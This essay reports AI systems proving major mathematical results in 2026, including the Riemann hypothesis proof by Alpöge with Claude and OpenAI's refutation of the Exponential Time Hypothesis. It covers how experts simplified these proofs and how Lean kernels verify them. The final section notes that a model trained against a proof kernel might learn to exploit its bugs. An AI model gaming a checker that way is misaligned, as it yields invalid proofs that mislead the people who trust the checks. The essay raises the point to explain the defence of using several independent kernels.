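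OpenAI gave three specialists early access to the proof: Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, who had proposed the hypothesis, and Ryan Williams, who had long doubted it. They spent ten days making the proof more readable before OpenAI published it on October 26, according to Geekweek's *Sztuczna inteligencja obaliła słynną hipotezę. Matematycy łapią się za głowy*. Researchers posted simpler proofs within days of its publication, as Lance Fortnow reports in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026). This is a good sign that people had grasped the main idea. Both companies' models reached similar results on the same day, so the idea was probably not specific to one network.

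Impagliazzo was still unhappy. In The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026), he says he would have preferred the refutation to be "discovered by a human who could explain their thought process". When people solve a problem, he says, they also share how they thought of the solution, which is often worth more than the solution itself.

### The Riemann hypothesis

Riemann's hypothesis of 1859 describes how evenly the prime numbers are spread. A standard formula estimates 455,055,614 primes below ten billion, which is 3,103 too high. If the hypothesis is true, the error at that point can't exceed about 92,000, and a similar limit applies to every larger number, growing slightly faster than the number's square root.

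On November 20 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released the proof he had found with Claude. It builds on an argument that Sergei Stepanov published in 1969 for a simpler setting, in which polynomials replace whole numbers. To show that an equation has few solutions, Stepanov built a polynomial for which every solution is a repeated root. A polynomial of degree 1,000 has at most 1,000 roots, counting repeats, so if each solution is repeated ten times, there can be at most 100 solutions. You can detect repeated roots by taking derivatives, but whole numbers have no derivatives, which had kept mathematicians from extending the argument to them.

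Alpöge found a simpler problem in which two ideas combined to get around this, and steered the work towards a similar situation for the primes. The substitute for repeated roots is a chain of theta lifts, operations that turn a function with one kind of symmetry into a function with another. Claude suggested making the chain √X steps long for a sum over the numbers up to X. Zvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* quotes a statement in which Alpöge expected this one line to make mathematicians "fall out of their chairs".

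He didn't fully understand the result himself. In a footnote, he wrote that he wasn't yet an expert in the parts Claude had worked out and his account of them "might make zero sense", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*. But the first explanations for human readers appeared within days. The lengths in the table come from Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) and Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %*.

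| Version | Length | Produced by |
|---|---|---|
| Original Lean code, November 20 | 17.4 million lines | Alpöge and Claude |
| Readable Lean code, November 25 | About 300,000 lines | Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, with Claude |
| Compact Lean code, November 25 | About 76,000 lines | The same group |
| Draft in ordinary mathematical language, November 22 | 265 pages, with gaps | Michael Rubinstein, with several AI models |
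| Step-by-step exposition | 1,155 pages | Bartosz Naskręcki, with AI |
| Step-by-step exposition | 1,687 pages | The rh-lean-roadmap project, with AI |

Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, also checked the compact code by computer and found no errors. Root.cz reports that he explains the core argument in 15 steps. One central idea is to build objects that are both highly divisible and limited in size. These two properties conflict. For example, the only whole number smaller than 1,024 that is divisible by 1,024 is zero.

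In March 2026 the mathematician Terence Tao said that a proof would probably need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. Rubinstein's account suggests that the proof makes a new connection, since it links the primes to elliptic curves and theta functions, which mathematicians have studied since the 19th century. By early December some leading mathematicians were starting to understand the proof, but nobody had reviewed the long expositions in full.

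### Are the concepts alien?

So far the answer seems to be mostly no. In each of these cases, the surprising step combines or modifies things specialists already knew. Henry Yuen is an expert on one of the problems OpenAI's model solved in August. He called another of its results, an example of a non-sofic group, simple and easy to describe (Yuen 2026, *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*).

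Sometimes people had missed a solution out of habit. An AI solution to another of Erdős's problems relies on the von Mangoldt function, Λ, which equals log p at any power of a prime p and zero everywhere else. Adding up Λ over the divisors of a number gives the number's logarithm. For 12, the divisors 2 and 4 contribute log 2 each and 3 contributes log 3, which makes log 12. Every number theorist knows this, but people working on the problem had found it natural to translate it into probability, where they had no reason to try Λ. One commentator compared the solution to a chess opening that players had overlooked as a matter of taste. In another case the obstacle was apparently an error. According to Quanta Magazine, an influential 1996 paper had said that an object Alpöge later found with AI couldn't exist.

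This is similar to what the grandmasters found in AlphaZero's chess puzzles, but it is weaker evidence against the intuition about alien concepts, because these models were trained on much of the mathematics people have written. Even AlphaProof worked with definitions people had written in Lean. People also chose the questions. In August Noam Brown of OpenAI said that its Astra model wasn't building new branches of mathematics or posing interesting conjectures (The Algorithmic Bridge). Unfamiliar concepts would be most likely to appear in that kind of work.

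A proof may also be a poor record of how the model found it, since a model could search very differently from a person and still write down an argument that people can follow. OpenAI published its agents' reasoning for only ten of the October problems, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026).

### Could people have seen it coming?

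These cases support the weaker form of the unpredictability intuition. According to Zvi, a week before Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, forecasters still expected one around 2035. The people who knew the Unique Games Conjecture best hadn't found the code that settled it.

The stronger form, that people couldn't understand such results even after seeing them, has proved wrong for the proofs experts have studied closely. Specialists took days to simplify the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis and weeks to explain most of the Unique Games proof. Whether people can understand the Riemann proof is still uncertain, because a 15-step outline leaves out a lot, but the trend has been towards shorter and clearer versions.

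The number of proofs may turn out to be a bigger obstacle to understanding than their strangeness. If each of the 372 October problems took one expert three weeks of full-time study, the total would be about 21 years of work. Mathematicians can divide the work, but few are qualified to read any given proof, and more proofs keep arriving. *Slopocalypse*, a blog post, called the release a disorganized mess and argued that mathematicians want new understanding, and that solved problems are only a proxy for it. AI can also help with the reading, as it did for Moshkovitz and Rubinstein. People would then depend on AI to explain what AI had found, which works better when they can check the explanation.

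### How much of this came from reinforcement learning?

DeepMind published AlphaProof's method, which clearly relied heavily on RL. Outsiders can't tell how much RL contributed to the autumn results, because OpenAI and Anthropic haven't published how they trained the models behind them, including the data, the rewards and the amount of RL. OpenAI also withheld its exact prompts and the computing time for each problem. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, said people should treat claims that a single agent solved a problem in one go as unverified until others can use the model, according to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. Running the proofs through a proof checker can't resolve his doubt, which is about how the model found them.

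RL is a likely cause, since mathematics suits verifiable rewards and Wei credited RL for the 2025 Olympiad result. But better pretraining, longer reasoning and the software around a model could all have contributed. In November, a startup called Physical Superintelligence used its own software and an internal Claude model to prove a conjecture about quantum computing that Aaronson had co-written in 2009. Aaronson knew about the proof weeks before the public did, but still couldn't say how much the software had contributed. In the Riemann case, another possible factor was guidance from Alpöge, who worked with Claude for about six weeks.

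Yudkowsky wrote that the methods behind the Riemann proof should make AI very good at anything people can definitely test, including the work of improving AI. Understanding AI says the systems' ability may not spread far beyond mathematics and code. If RL on checkable problems produced most of that ability, the largest gains should come where such problems are plentiful.

### Accepting a proof without understanding it

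Mathematicians could rely on Alpöge's proof a day after he released it, before anybody understood it. A small program called the kernel checks every step of a Lean proof against basic rules of logic. Kernels can have bugs, and a model trained to write proofs that a kernel accepts might learn to exploit them, so programmers have written several kernels in different languages. The same bug is unlikely to appear in all of them, as Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains.

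People still have to check that the code states the right theorem. According to Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času*, OpenAI's Lean code for the Exponential Time Hypothesis proves a slightly weaker time bound than its paper does, though one still strong enough to refute the hypothesis. But a theorem's statement is usually short enough for experts to read, however long the proof is. Without a formal proof, readers have less protection against errors. Hindustan Times reports that only 127 of the 372 October problems came with one, and the three manuscripts that OpenAI soon withdrew had none.

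No comparable check exists for an AI's plan to run a company or fight a war. Nobody can write down everything the plan should achieve, and everything it should leave alone, in a statement that a kernel could check, and the steps depend on how people and markets will react. Unneeded steps are also much more dangerous in a plan, because they have effects when somebody carries them out. Alpöge said that his original code was full of garbage, which did no harm because the kernel had checked that the conclusion followed.
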